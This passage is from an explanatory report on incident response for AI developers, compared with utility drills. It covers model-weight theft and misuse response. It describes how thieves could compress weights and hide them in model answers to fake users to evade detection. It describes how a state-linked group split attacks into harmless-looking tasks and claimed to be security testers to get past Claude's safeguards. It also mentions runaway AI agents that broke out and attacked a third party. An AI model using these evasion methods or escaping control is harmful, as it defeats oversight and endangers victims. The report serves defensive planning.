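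A tabletop exercise would almost certainly not have revealed the commercial models' refusals, because someone would have proposed using AI to analyse the logs and the discussion would have moved on. A full-scale exercise with realistic attack data would have revealed the problem, but so would a much smaller test in which one analyst submitted an old attack log to the model the team planned to use. After the incident, the lawyer Valeska Bloch gave companies similar advice in *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, recommending both simulations of attacks by autonomous AI and access to a trusted model that responders can host themselves.

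By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with the family of models involved and locking their weights. On 29 July, it shut down another saved version from the same family that it had since found. This late discovery may be the most useful detail of the response for a developer worried about its weights. In a tabletop exercise, participants can say "we lock down the weights" without having to do it. Asking staff to find every copy, and then checking whether they missed one, would be a far better test.

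## Can a fast response still help once model weights are being stolen?

A developer can't lock a copy of its weights that is on a thief's server. Unlike a blackout, a theft can't be reversed, so people who favour prevention think developers should put their money and their best security staff into stopping thieves from copying the weights, and shouldn't expect much from rehearsing their response to a theft.

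### The case for prevention first

A report on securing model weights by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, lists only two other things that thieves need to run a stolen model: computing power and the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent for about 750 words. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) adds that thieves can remove the safety training that the developer gave the model before release. The developer also can't see what the thieves ask the model, or stop them by closing an account.

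A response team can't act until someone alerts it, but prevention works even against attackers nobody notices. If staff accounts can't read the weights directly, an intruder who hijacks one can't use it to copy the weights, even if the intrusion goes undetected for a year.

Prevention and drills also compete for the same people. Thiergart said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still had weights on their laptops. An engineer who spends a week moving those copies to a central server permanently removes one way to steal them. Spending that week in an exercise leaves the copies on the laptops and, at best, helps the company notice a theft a little sooner.

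RAND's report gave this view a yardstick. It defines five security levels (SLs) by the attackers that a system at each level can probably stop. Each level keeps the measures of the levels below and adds more, such as these:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Added protection for the weights | Added response, detection or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attackers who try targets at random | Basic encryption | A team able to handle a rudimentary breach |
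| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on laptops | Qualified responders on call around the clock |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and malicious insiders | No direct read access, even for authorised staff | Honeypots, such as a fake copy of the weights that sets off an alarm |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how much data can leave | Repeated attempts by staff and software to smuggle data out |
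| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storing weights | An active search for undiscovered software flaws |

RAND calls for responders to be on call at the second level of its scheme, long before the most expensive protections. The scheme therefore doesn't support finishing prevention before preparing to respond. Some of the detection measures are weaker than they sound, though. RAND notes that many experts think honeypots don't work.

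### Developers are probably near the middle of the scale

Outsiders can't inspect the companies' defences, so any rating on this scale is an informed guess. Thiergart, who co-leads a task force that aims to make SL5 possible for American developers, estimated in May 2025 that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the models that companies use internally, put them at roughly SL3. It also reports that Anthropic has limited the bandwidth leaving its systems. Anthropic enforces this limit on the network, but SL4 would require enforcing it in hardware.

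The same commentary describes a breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. It doesn't report that the group copied the weights, but a company that has trouble controlling who uses a model through a contractor may also have trouble controlling who can read its files.

The companies' own security targets are mostly below the highest level. According to METR, Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for models that could significantly help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends SL4 only for a model that could replace any of Google's AI research teams, and says the whole field would have to adopt that level together. Anthropic also recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for the industry, but can't promise to follow that recommendation alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy,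 notes that Anthropic hasn't lowered its existing protections. Anthropic designed those protections to stop criminals, employees and untargeted state campaigns, but not states that devise new methods of attack, according to METR's excerpt from the 2025 policy.

xAI says its security is good enough to stop a motivated thief without state backing, which *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* calls very implausible.

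RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024, and Thiergart said a year later that the industry wasn't on track for it. A capable state that badly wants a developer's weights can therefore probably still get into the developer's network. That is a fair reason to speed up work on prevention, but until developers reach SL5, the outcome of such an attack will depend partly on what responders can do that day.

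### How long the copying takes

The time to copy a file over a network depends on its size and the speed of the connection. RAND wrote in 2024 that some leading models already took up a terabyte or more, which is 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second needs

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits per second, the same file takes about 9.3 days. The time from the start of the transfer to its end is the copying window.

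Suppose practice lets responders block the transfer 2.5 hours after it starts instead of 4. These times and connection speeds are illustrative.

| Connection | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Share copied in 4 hours | Share copied in 2.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 100% | 100% |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 18% | 11% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 1.8% | 1.1% |

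Practice doesn't help on the fastest connection, because the thieves finish before either team acts, and on the slowest connection they get very little either way. Practice makes the clearest difference if copying the whole file takes between 2.5 and 4 hours, because only the faster team interrupts the copy. Even then, if copying takes three hours, the thieves would still get 83% of the file.

A response can take longer than the assumed four hours. In July 2026, OpenAI began stopping its runaway agents 5 hours and 34 minutes after an alert. At 100 megabits per second, a thief could copy a quarter of a terabyte in that time, and more if the copying had started before the alert.

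### Is part of a model worth stealing?

In the middle row of the table, the share of the model stolen falls from 18% to 11%, which helps only if the smaller share is worth less to a thief. Nobody seems to know whether it is. RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities, because many models consist of specialised sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few at a time. RAND is unsure whether 1% would be any use. If a partial copy becomes dangerous at some threshold, the reduction helps only when that threshold lies between 11% and 18%.

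A thief can also shrink the file before sending it. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size. The terabyte then becomes 100 gigabytes, which takes 2.2 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Both of the imaginary response teams would arrive too late, and the improvement from 18% to 11% would disappear.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how far a thief could compress a model. Ordinary compression has to leave a model fast enough to run, but a thief can accept much rougher compression and repair the damage later with extra training. The team reduced a small model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the data used to train the original. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only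 from 56.5% to 54.9%.

They call this 16-fold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. A larger model, with less retraining, did worse, and its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits per parameter. They based their highest figures, of 100-fold and more, on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and didn't fully test how well those models performed. RAND's tenfold allowance therefore looks reasonable, but 100-fold is still speculative.

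Brown and colleagues also tried training a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. Another of their defences regularly transforms the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. This would hinder a thief who came back for the rest after responders interrupted the theft at 11%. The researchers found a way to undo the transformation and quickly recovered one layer of a model, but recovering a whole model looked much harder.

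### The theft that takes months

Careful thieves may not send a large file at all. Brown and colleagues imagine an attacker who has already broken into the server and hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers to fake customers. The attack takes

days = compressed size ÷ (data sent to each user per day × fake users × share of the data that can hide stolen bits).

If the developer has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft on any given day, the attacker's chance of finishing is (1 − p) raised to the number of days the theft takes.

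Their example is a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, which take up 3.6 terabytes. The attacker controls 200,000 fake accounts, the most the researchers think could escape suspicion, and can use a tenth of each answer. With text alone, the theft would take 6,000 days, or about 188 if the attacker compressed the weights 32 times. If each account also received one image a day, the compressed theft would take less than four days. Compression this strong noticeably damages a model. At a similar level, the small model lost about eight points on the knowledge test.

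Cutting the time a team needs to block the attack from 4 hours to 2.5 would make almost no difference to a theft lasting 188 days, whereas detecting the theft matters far more. With the researchers' assumed 0.1% chance of detection per day, the attacker succeeds 83% of the time. If the developer could raise that chance to 1%, an illustrative figure, the formula gives a success rate of 15%. For the four-day theft, the same improvement would lower the success rate only from 99.6% to 96%, so the developer would first have to slow the theft down for better detection to help much.

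### Drills and limits on outgoing data work together

The surest way to slow the theft of model weights is to limit how much data can leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models produce, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network.

For SL4, RAND suggests a hardware limit on outgoing data, such as 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that would be 50 gigabytes a year. A thief who compressed the weights tenfold and used the entire allowance would need two years to steal them, so responding to an alert in four hours rather than four days would make little difference.

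Answers sent to customers also count toward this limit, and RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether that is practical. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical customer receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. At that rate, 50 gigabytes a year would roughly serve 4,600 customers from each protected site, but their example assumes 100 million daily users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the answers, which could keep the limit low because text compresses much better than weights do. It also proposes that the most capable models could send only very short answers to a weaker model outside the protected site, which would write the full text.

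A developer that trusts its responders can set a looser limit. The amount a thief can take before responders block the transfer is

loss = limit on outgoing data × time to block.

Suppose the developer is willing to lose 1 gigabyte, which is 1% of a one-terabyte model compressed tenfold. If its staff need four hours to block a transfer, the limit on outgoing data has to be about 0.56 megabits per second. If they need 2.5 hours, the limit can be 0.89 megabits per second, or 60% higher. On the same assumptions as before, that would serve about 320,000 text customers. Practice that shortened the response would therefore have a measurable benefit even if no theft ever happened, because the developer could serve more people at the same risk.

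The looser limit, however, works only if somebody notices the theft. If nobody did, the thieves would have the whole compressed model in just over ten days, compared with two years under RAND's limit. This trade-off is an inference from the two papers and RAND's report, none of which discusses drills in this way. It suggests that a developer should measure how long it would take to copy its weights before spending much on faster response. If they can be copied out in an hour, the money should go into slowing the copying. Drills make sense once copying takes longer than staff need to respond.

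Thieves can also take valuable information that barely shows up in outgoing traffic. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that someone can pass on some of a developer's methods in a brief conversation. American security agencies have warned that six companies based in China extracted capabilities from American models through large-scale distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The answers leave as ordinary customer traffic, so a traffic cap loose enough for customers may not prevent distillation. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform significantly worse than the original, so a thief still has a reason to want the weights.

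### What remains to be decided after the copy is complete

Response can't undo a completed theft, as supporters of prevention point out. But the developer still has several urgent decisions to make, and it will probably make them slowly if it has never discussed them. RAND acknowledges that planning for the aftermath matters but leaves it out of its report, so most of what follows is inference.

Staff first have to find out what the thieves took. Companies keep several versions of a model, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists some that are more dangerous than the public one, such as versions without safeguards that staff use for testing. Network traffic records can help even if nobody was watching them during the theft. If the full model is a terabyte and the records show that 50 gigabytes left the network, the thieves may have a compressed version but can't have the full one.

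RAND also recommends that developers encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a separate system. If thieves copied the encrypted file but not the key, the developer can encrypt its own weights again with a new key and destroy the old one. The stolen file should then stay unreadable. This is the only case in which a fast response could make a finished copy useless, and staff could easily miss the chance if they assumed it was too late to act.

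Shutting the intruders out is still worthwhile after they have the weights, because they may also want the next model, which is still in training, or the code that runs the current one. Customers need protection too, because the intruders may have reached their data. The intruders can also use the stolen weights to search privately for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, then try those prompts on the version that customers use.

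RAND recommends that developers report severe breaches to law enforcement from SL2 upwards. Legal deadlines may dictate the timing, but reporting early is also useful because a government may be able to seize a server or identify a foreign intelligence service, neither of which a developer can do.

Hours probably matter most when the developer is warning likely victims. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, the companies that maintain widely used software need to know. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from a flaw's discovery to a confirmed exploit has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A warning delayed a week by legal review could arrive too late. The developer still has the model, and could give defenders access to it so that they find the flaws first.

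A developer can trace a stolen copy only if it prepared before the theft. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit mark in a model's weights that could record when and where each copy was made. Adding the mark took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it in full after further training. They didn't test whether a thief who knew about the mark could remove it. Reading the mark requires the stolen weights, so it would help if the thieves published the model or the police seized it, but not if a foreign state used the model in secret.

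Executives then have to decide what to do with related models. They might pause work on the next one until staff have fixed the security flaw, or delay its release. For the stolen model, there may instead be a case for widening access. RAND points out that once a model is public, securing particular copies no longer has any value. If the thieves have posted the weights online, keeping the model from legitimate defenders may only put the defenders at a disadvantage. But while a single thief has the copy, the developer's restrictions still help, because they keep the model from everyone else.

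Most of these decisions turn on authority and contacts, so staff can rehearse them in a tabletop exercise.

### Utilities lose things for good too

Grid damage can be permanent or slow to repair, so reversibility doesn't fully distinguish it from weight theft. An attack can destroy a large transformer, and a replacement can take a year or more because manufacturers usually build them to order. People who depend on medical equipment can die in a blackout.

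| Step | Utility under attack | Developer whose weights thieves have copied |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Customers notice the blackout, even if the SOC missed the intruder | Nothing stops working |
| Containment | Helps at any stage, by limiting how far the damage spreads | Limits the copy only inside the copying window, and later protects whatever the thieves haven't taken |
| Eradication | Removes the attacker's control of the grid | Removes the intruder, who can still use the copy |
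| Recovery | Power returns, though some equipment and lives may be lost | Systems return to normal, but the developer no longer has sole possession |
| Remaining harm | Falls sharply once the power is back | May not have begun |

A developer can't regain sole possession of a stolen model, whereas a utility can replace a lost power transformer and often reroute electricity in the meantime. The theft may matter less as newer models overtake the stolen one, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon will still be dangerous.

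The last row of the table favours the developer. A blackout does harm from the first minute, while thieves have to set up the model and use it before it can do harm. If they compressed it heavily, they also have to retrain it. The developer and the government may have days or weeks to warn people before the worst damage. How much damage they could prevent is unknown, since it would depend on what the thieves wanted and whether anyone could act on the warning.

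### The theft nobody notices

A fast response can help only if the developer discovers the theft, which it may never do. RAND writes that most intrusions by advanced attackers, such as state agencies, go undiscovered for years. The study it cites is about how long software flaws stay secret, so the claim may be too strong. But undiscovered thefts don't appear in statistics, so it would be hard to show that they are rare.

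An insider might not need the network. A terabyte fits on a portable drive, and limits on outgoing traffic don't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. Colleagues sometimes notice that something is wrong. RAND cites a US Defense Department report in which people had seen worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, though that figure excludes thieves who were never caught.

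A drill that opens with an alert can't prepare staff for a theft that triggers none. SL4's repeated attempts to smuggle data out are better preparation, because they show which routes are open and whether anyone notices. A developer could also rehearse a late discovery, in which a government agency calls to say it has found what looks like a six-month-old copy of the company's model on a foreign server. Staff might then learn that the traffic records from the time of the theft are gone because the company deletes them after ninety days.

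## Is serious misuse closer to a grid incident?

Misuse of a hosted model, unlike weight theft, leaves the developer in control because every request still passes through its servers. Staff can close an account during an attack and restore service later, much as a utility can isolate a compromised substation. Utilities' containment drills should therefore suit misuse better than theft.

The comparison with a grid incident is an inference, and it fits some kinds of misuse better than others. A developer can interrupt a criminal who needs the model for weeks of hacking, but someone who wanted a single dangerous answer may already have it by the time the developer acts.

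### From one account to the whole model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists the ways a developer can restrict a model after release. The table orders the main ones from narrow to broad. Some of the drawbacks it gives are inferences.

| Measure | Example | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Ban users | Block an account or a group of addresses | None if the ban is right, but a wrongly banned customer loses everything |
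| Limit the rate of use | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Automated tools stall |
| Restrict functions | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take in, or stop it browsing the web | Products that need the function fail, as do long prompts |
| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes applications | Customers in those fields need a substitute |
| Roll back | Return everyone to an earlier version | Results get worse, and some software may break |
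| Allow only vetted users | Keep emergency services connected and cut off the rest | Most customers lose access |
| Withdraw the model | Take it off the market or power down its servers | Everything built on it stops, which in some industries could cost lives |

Developers can combine these measures. They might cap prompts for everyone except emergency services, or let outside auditors keep a function that other users lose. A utility has a similar range of choices, from disconnecting one line to blacking out a district. In both industries, the broader step protects better against the attacker but is worse for customers.

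Companies could withdraw models more easily when fewer people depended on them. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days, before either had many products built on it. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model as more customers came to rely on it.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A government restriction led to a large withdrawal of AI models in June 2026. On 12 June the United States applied export controls to two of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and required the company to cut off foreign nationals at once. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

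According to *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models* (Siddiqui, 2026), the government was worried about a jailbreak that let users scan software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that the flaw was minor and that competing models such as GPT-5.5 had it too.

The order covered only some users, but Anthropic had to cut off all of them because it lacked one piece of information about each customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the practical business impact went well beyond foreign nationals. Companies had built access to such models into internal tools and autonomous agents, some of which send requests automatically.

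Anthropic restored access in stages. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that a group of American organisations regained Mythos 5 first, under a separate government approval. Anthropic also added a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block attempts to exploit software, according to *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after a suspension that *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) put at 19 days.

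The episode supports the comparison with the grid, since a developer shut down a major service and then restored it, starting with selected customers. It also suggests an inject that would be easy to run. Organizers could order the players to cut off one category of user within the hour, such as everyone in a particular country or industry, and see whether they can do it without cutting off everyone else.

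### The IAPS framework, stage by stage

O'Brien and colleagues built their framework on NIST's older guidance for handling computer security incidents. It has four stages.

To prepare, the developer works out how people could cause grave harm with the model and sets a trigger for each threat. In one example, on biological weapons, the trigger is evidence that someone is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Staff then call an emergency meeting, keep safety-critical customers connected and move everyone else to the previous generation of the model until they have fixed the problem. The developer also agrees fallbacks with customers in advance, writes them into contracts and trains staff on the plan.

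The plan has to name who can order a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues describe one way to share that authority, the cord on Toyota's assembly line that lets any worker stop production. They suggest automatic restrictions where people would respond too slowly.

Monitoring uses the model's inputs and outputs, repeated tests of its abilities, reports from users, and the news. Analysts sort alerts into real incidents, approved activity such as penetration tests, and false alarms. They pass serious cases up to the head of the security operations center and then to the chief information security officer.

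During execution, the developer alerts government agencies and other companies, judges how severe the incident is and contains it. If someone is using the model to design a pathogen, the developer can contain the incident by closing their account, but staff still have to change the model so that the next person can't do the same, which can take a lot of testing. If the first user has already circulated the design, containment has failed, though restricting access may still prevent other incidents.

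Recovery means testing the repaired model, ideally with outside testers, before returning it to service. The developer notifies customers, may compensate them, and reviews why its earlier safeguards missed the problem. This gives players a much clearer goal than after a weight theft, although restoring the model does not help the people harmed by its misuse.

One of the paper's invented scenarios would make a good exercise as it stands. Between one and two in the morning, a model starts returning answers unrelated to users' requests. An automatic limit cuts off most customers, but the strange answers continue for the rest. By five, the SOC suspects a hack, and the chief executive and the chief information security officer are asleep. The team's leader consults the playbook and shuts the model down without asking anyone. A developer could find out in an afternoon whether its night shift has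 that authority and would dare to use it.

### What developers have adopted since

Tech Policy Press (December 2024) found that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all lacked clear, detailed plans for incidents after release. That is no longer fair to OpenAI, whose governance framework describes a response plan for AI safety incidents with several of the same steps. Anthropic's 2025 pledge to run exercises covered severe jailbreaks.

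Companies already use other parts of the toolkit. Anthropic regularly bans accounts and adds classifiers. In September 2026 Google gave its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, a restricted release instead of a public one, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. That amounts to allowing only selected users from the first day, so the developer doesn't have to take the model away later. METR identified conditions for halting deployment as a common element of developers' policies, but these mostly concern whether to release a model, and an exercise would need conditions for withdrawing one that customers already use.

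These examples don't show whether any developer has agreed fallbacks with its customers or decided in advance what level of misuse would justify a withdrawal. They also don't show that the IAPS framework caused the changes. O'Brien and colleagues expected company staff to know much of the framework's content already.

### Thirty targets and ten days

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the agent to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Over the next ten days, staff banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities (Anthropic, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025).

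Ten days is the closest thing to a published response time for this case. It covers the period from detection to the end of an investigation, so the first ban may have come within hours and the last more than a week later. The figure also excludes the time the attackers were active before detection.

A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), illustrates how much can happen in that time. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into one software company and were stealing its data in bulk within hours. At another company, they used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of its cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic banned the accounts and contacted victims, but its description of the case doesn't include the time between detection and the bans.

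A ban the next day is too late for a company that loses its data in three hours, but it can still protect the attackers' next target. In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. If the attacks were evenly spaced, stopping the campaign a day sooner would have spared seven or eight of those companies.

Misuse that continues from victim to victim resembles an attack spreading through a grid, where each hour saved prevents some of the damage. This resemblance is the best reason to think that faster responders help more against misuse than against weight theft.

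### When the attacker looks like a customer

A grid operator who sees a breaker open without a command knows something is wrong, but misuse often gives no such signal. The group in the 2025 case split its attacks into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude they worked for a security firm doing defensive testing. Real security firms send very similar requests, and this resemblance led commercial models to refuse Hugging Face's requests in July 2026.

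Even a very accurate classifier will flag mostly innocent people when attackers are rare. Suppose 100 of a developer's million accounts belong to attackers. A classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else will flag 99 attackers and about 1,000 innocent customers. If staff banned every flagged account, roughly ten in eleven bans would be mistakes.

Organisers should therefore hide a few cases of misuse among many ordinary sessions, some of them from genuine penetration testers, and count wrongful bans as well as missed attackers. The players should include the analysts who read flagged conversations and somebody who can phone a customer and ask what they are doing.

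Stolen access makes the decision even harder. For about three weeks, ShinyHunters affiliates attacked other organisations using one victim's API key, the code a company's software uses to log in to the model. Anthropic also describes a hacktivist whose tool mixed its requests with those of the stolen keys' legitimate owners. Disabling a stolen key stops the attacker but also disconnects the owner until the owner installs a new one.

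O'Brien and colleagues anticipated a version of this in 2023. In one of their scenarios, a company considers restricting its model to vetted customers, then realises that attackers could break into the vetted accounts. Exercise organisers could reveal that the suspicious key belongs to a hospital's booking system. Players would have to contact the hospital, replace the key and decide how much more misuse to tolerate in the meantime.

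The conflict over evidence arises in misuse cases too. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early-stage proposal, would devote the first six hours to preserving evidence before interpreting it. Preserving a hosted model's logs should be easier than reading the memory of a dead relay. But if staff leave an account open to learn more about the attacker, any further harm falls on whichever organisation the attacker has broken into, which hasn't agreed to be part of the investigation.

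### The damage is on someone else's network

A utility knows when it has restored power. An AI developer can see that an account has stopped sending requests, but it can't see whether the attacker is still inside a victim's network. In the 2025 campaign, the attackers used Claude to help steal passwords and create backdoors. Banning the accounts ended Claude's part in the campaign, but any stolen passwords and backdoors remained usable until the victims dealt with them.

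The exercise should continue after players ban the account. Controllers could play a victim who has never dealt with the developer and suspects that its warning is a scam. The victim might then ask for the attacker's full conversation logs, which could contain another victim's data. Lawyers need to take part because the security team can't decide alone what to hand over. Ideally, a real company would play the victim, since it could check whether the information it gets is enough to find the intruder.

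The first warning may also come from outside the company. In one IAPS scenario, investigative journalists discover that agents running on a company's model are destabilising a small country's government, and the company learns of it from the news. In another, a wave of successful jailbreaks sets off the SOC's alarms at nearly the same time as posts about it appear on Twitter.

Most utility-style exercises send the opening alert to the security operations center. Some misuse exercises should instead begin with a journalist's call to the press office or a confused message to customer support, two teams that would not normally take part. Evaluators can time how long the news takes to reach somebody who can suspend an account. It would also help to make one early message vague and another wrong, because a large developer presumably receives many false accusations.

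### RAND's exercises, and a second model

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the three exercises that come closest to a published rehearsal of serious misuse. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, and ran them with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, fifteen to twenty officials played members of a cabinet facing a cybersecurity crisis.

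The scenario had two turns. In the first, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed advanced model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government could put pressure on the developer, which could restrict the model. The second turn introduced a competing model with equal abilities, few safeguards and openly available weights. Officials then lost that leverage, because no single company could cut the criminals off.

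Shamir and colleagues write that six issues dominated the discussions, though they list seven. One was when the pace and scale of the attacks turned a routine operational problem into a national crisis. Without agreed triggers, officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Their other concerns were these:

- Acting against a national champion. The state had funded FlowGPT's developer, so restricting the model meant admitting a failure of governance and harming a strategic asset.
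- Judging the risk. Officials had to rely on the developer's voluntary and possibly biased assessments, and wanted independent technical staff who could evaluate models.
- Preventing misuse of open-weight models, which are harder to monitor and safeguard.
- Protecting critical infrastructure. Proposals ranged from restricting access to the model to simulating attacks on vital systems, but agencies had no baseline review of which systems were most exposed.
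- Using the crisis to pay for lasting improvements while it had attention and political support.
- Working with allies. Officials disagreed over whether to share intelligence with a few trusted countries or more widely, perhaps even with adversaries, and found international negotiation too slow for a crisis.

Participants also wanted developers to give governments more information, and saw public funding and contracts as leverage to get it. They thought specific advice to the most exposed organisations would be more useful than a general warning or silence.

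These exercises were policy discussions and did not measure performance. The players had no logs to search or accounts to ban, so the exercises can't show how quickly a developer or a government would contain real misuse, or whether the officials would do better next time. They are better evidence of which decisions senior people find difficult.

The threshold problem probably applies inside a developer as well. A utility can count customers without power, but a developer that bans accounts every day needs some other way to tell when a ban is part of something serious. Organisers could give players a series of small cases, each easy to close on its own, and record when somebody first connects them and calls in the executives.

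The comparison with the grid may be weakest at the second turn. A utility can protect a substation by locking an attacker out of it, but a developer that bans a criminal protects nobody if the criminal can do the same work with another model. Paris Peace Forum (2026) reports that criminals and state-linked groups already try both proprietary and open-weight models for whole attacks. The European Commission (2026) expects the most advanced capabilities to become more accessible to criminals as open models improve.

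Bans still seem to hinder attackers. The group that attacked thirty AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and failed each time. It probably would not have kept trying if a freely available model had worked as well. How much a ban helps therefore depends on how far the developer's model is ahead of the alternatives, and an exercise can vary that lead from one run to the next.

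One inject that would test this directly is a victim's report, a day after the players ban the attacker, that the attacks have resumed, apparently with a rival's model. Staff from the rival should take part, or controllers should play them, so that the first team has to decide what information it can share. In another run, the attacker could switch to an open-weight model on rented servers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that cloud companies host most large-scale uses of AI and could help identify and shut down a harmful one, so a cloud company should take part in that exercise. If the attacker uses its own machines, no player can cut off access, and the developer can help most by working with likely victims to find and fix their weaknesses before the attacker reaches them.

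## Do drills work without a utility's regulator and mutual aid?

An AI developer that wants a rival and a cloud company in the same exercise needs someone who can persuade them to join. Utilities have institutions that help with this. Their regulator makes them test their response plans, their customers pay for the tests through their bills, and other utilities have agreed in advance that they may send specialists in an emergency. If utilities' exercises are useful mainly because of these arrangements, an AI developer that copies only the exercises may benefit much less.

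### What surrounds a utility's exercise

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards are legally binding on the companies that run the bulk power system. For the more important control systems, CIP-008 requires a utility to test its incident response plan at least once every 15 calendar months. For less important systems, *CIP-003-9* requires a test at least once every 36 months, and the utility must update the plan within 180 days of each test.

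Neither standard requires much realism. A utility can satisfy both with a tabletop exercise or by responding to a real reportable incident. GridEx also counts, but it takes place only every two years, so a utility under the 15-month rule needs another test in between. Graham suggests using E-ISAC's ready-made scenarios in the off years.

CIP-008 also requires a utility to notify E-ISAC and the federal government within one hour of determining that an attack has disrupted its work of keeping the grid reliable. For a failed attempt, the deadline is the end of the next day. Both deadlines run from the utility's own determination, so a utility that takes three weeks to recognise an intrusion can still report on time.

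Regulated utilities can usually ask to recover reasonable costs from their customers, and their managers can easily justify the cost of a test that federal rules require. An AI developer's security chief has to justify the cost of a drill to people who want the engineers to work on the next model.

Once the president declares a grid security emergency, the Energy Secretary can also give utilities direct orders, a power Congress granted in 2015. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the secretary can renew it. In the 2018 Liberty Eclipse exercise, players had to keep one building powered under a fictional order of this kind.

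A utility that runs out of specialists can turn to Cyber Mutual Assistance, a programme that the industry traces to GridEx III. Gas companies also take part, and members can ask for help before an expected disruption as well as during one. Helping is voluntary, so a utility that relies on the programme needs other members to be willing to help and not under attack themselves.

### What eight utilities' plans contained

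The *Cyber Planning for Response and Recovery Study* (2020) describes the plans that eight utilities had written under these rules. Staff from NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, wrote the study after visiting the utilities and asking how each would respond at every stage of an intrusion. To get frank answers, they promised not to reveal which utility had told them what. Some of the eight had volunteered, so their plans may have been better than average.

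The plans were most specific about who had the authority to act. Some let an operator disconnect the control network from the office network without asking anyone, and a few utilities would do so before an intruder had reached the control network. The utilities stressed that they had to practise this, because staff need to know how the equipment behaves once it is disconnected. An AI developer whose night shift is allowed to disconnect a training cluster would also need to know how the cluster behaves afterwards.

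FERC and NERC also warn that disconnecting can backfire, because some malware wipes the machine it is on when it loses contact with the attacker. The plans therefore set out when staff should watch an intruder and when they should disconnect immediately, without prescribing every step. An AI developer whose weights are being stolen would usually have a stronger reason to disconnect immediately, since watching gives the thief time to finish copying them.

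The utilities had no common definition of a suspicious event. Staff at some utilities judged events by instinct. Others used flow charts with fixed thresholds, which helped them decide quickly when to start the full response. Interpreting a very simple chart still takes experience, while a complicated one is hard to use under pressure.

Several utilities had partly resolved the conflict between saving evidence and restoring service by running some of their systems as virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Staff can save a snapshot of a virtual machine, including the contents of its memory, and restore a clean copy within minutes. By inference, this should also work well for the parts of an AI developer's network that already run on virtual machines, but a snapshot won't show what an intruder did elsewhere.

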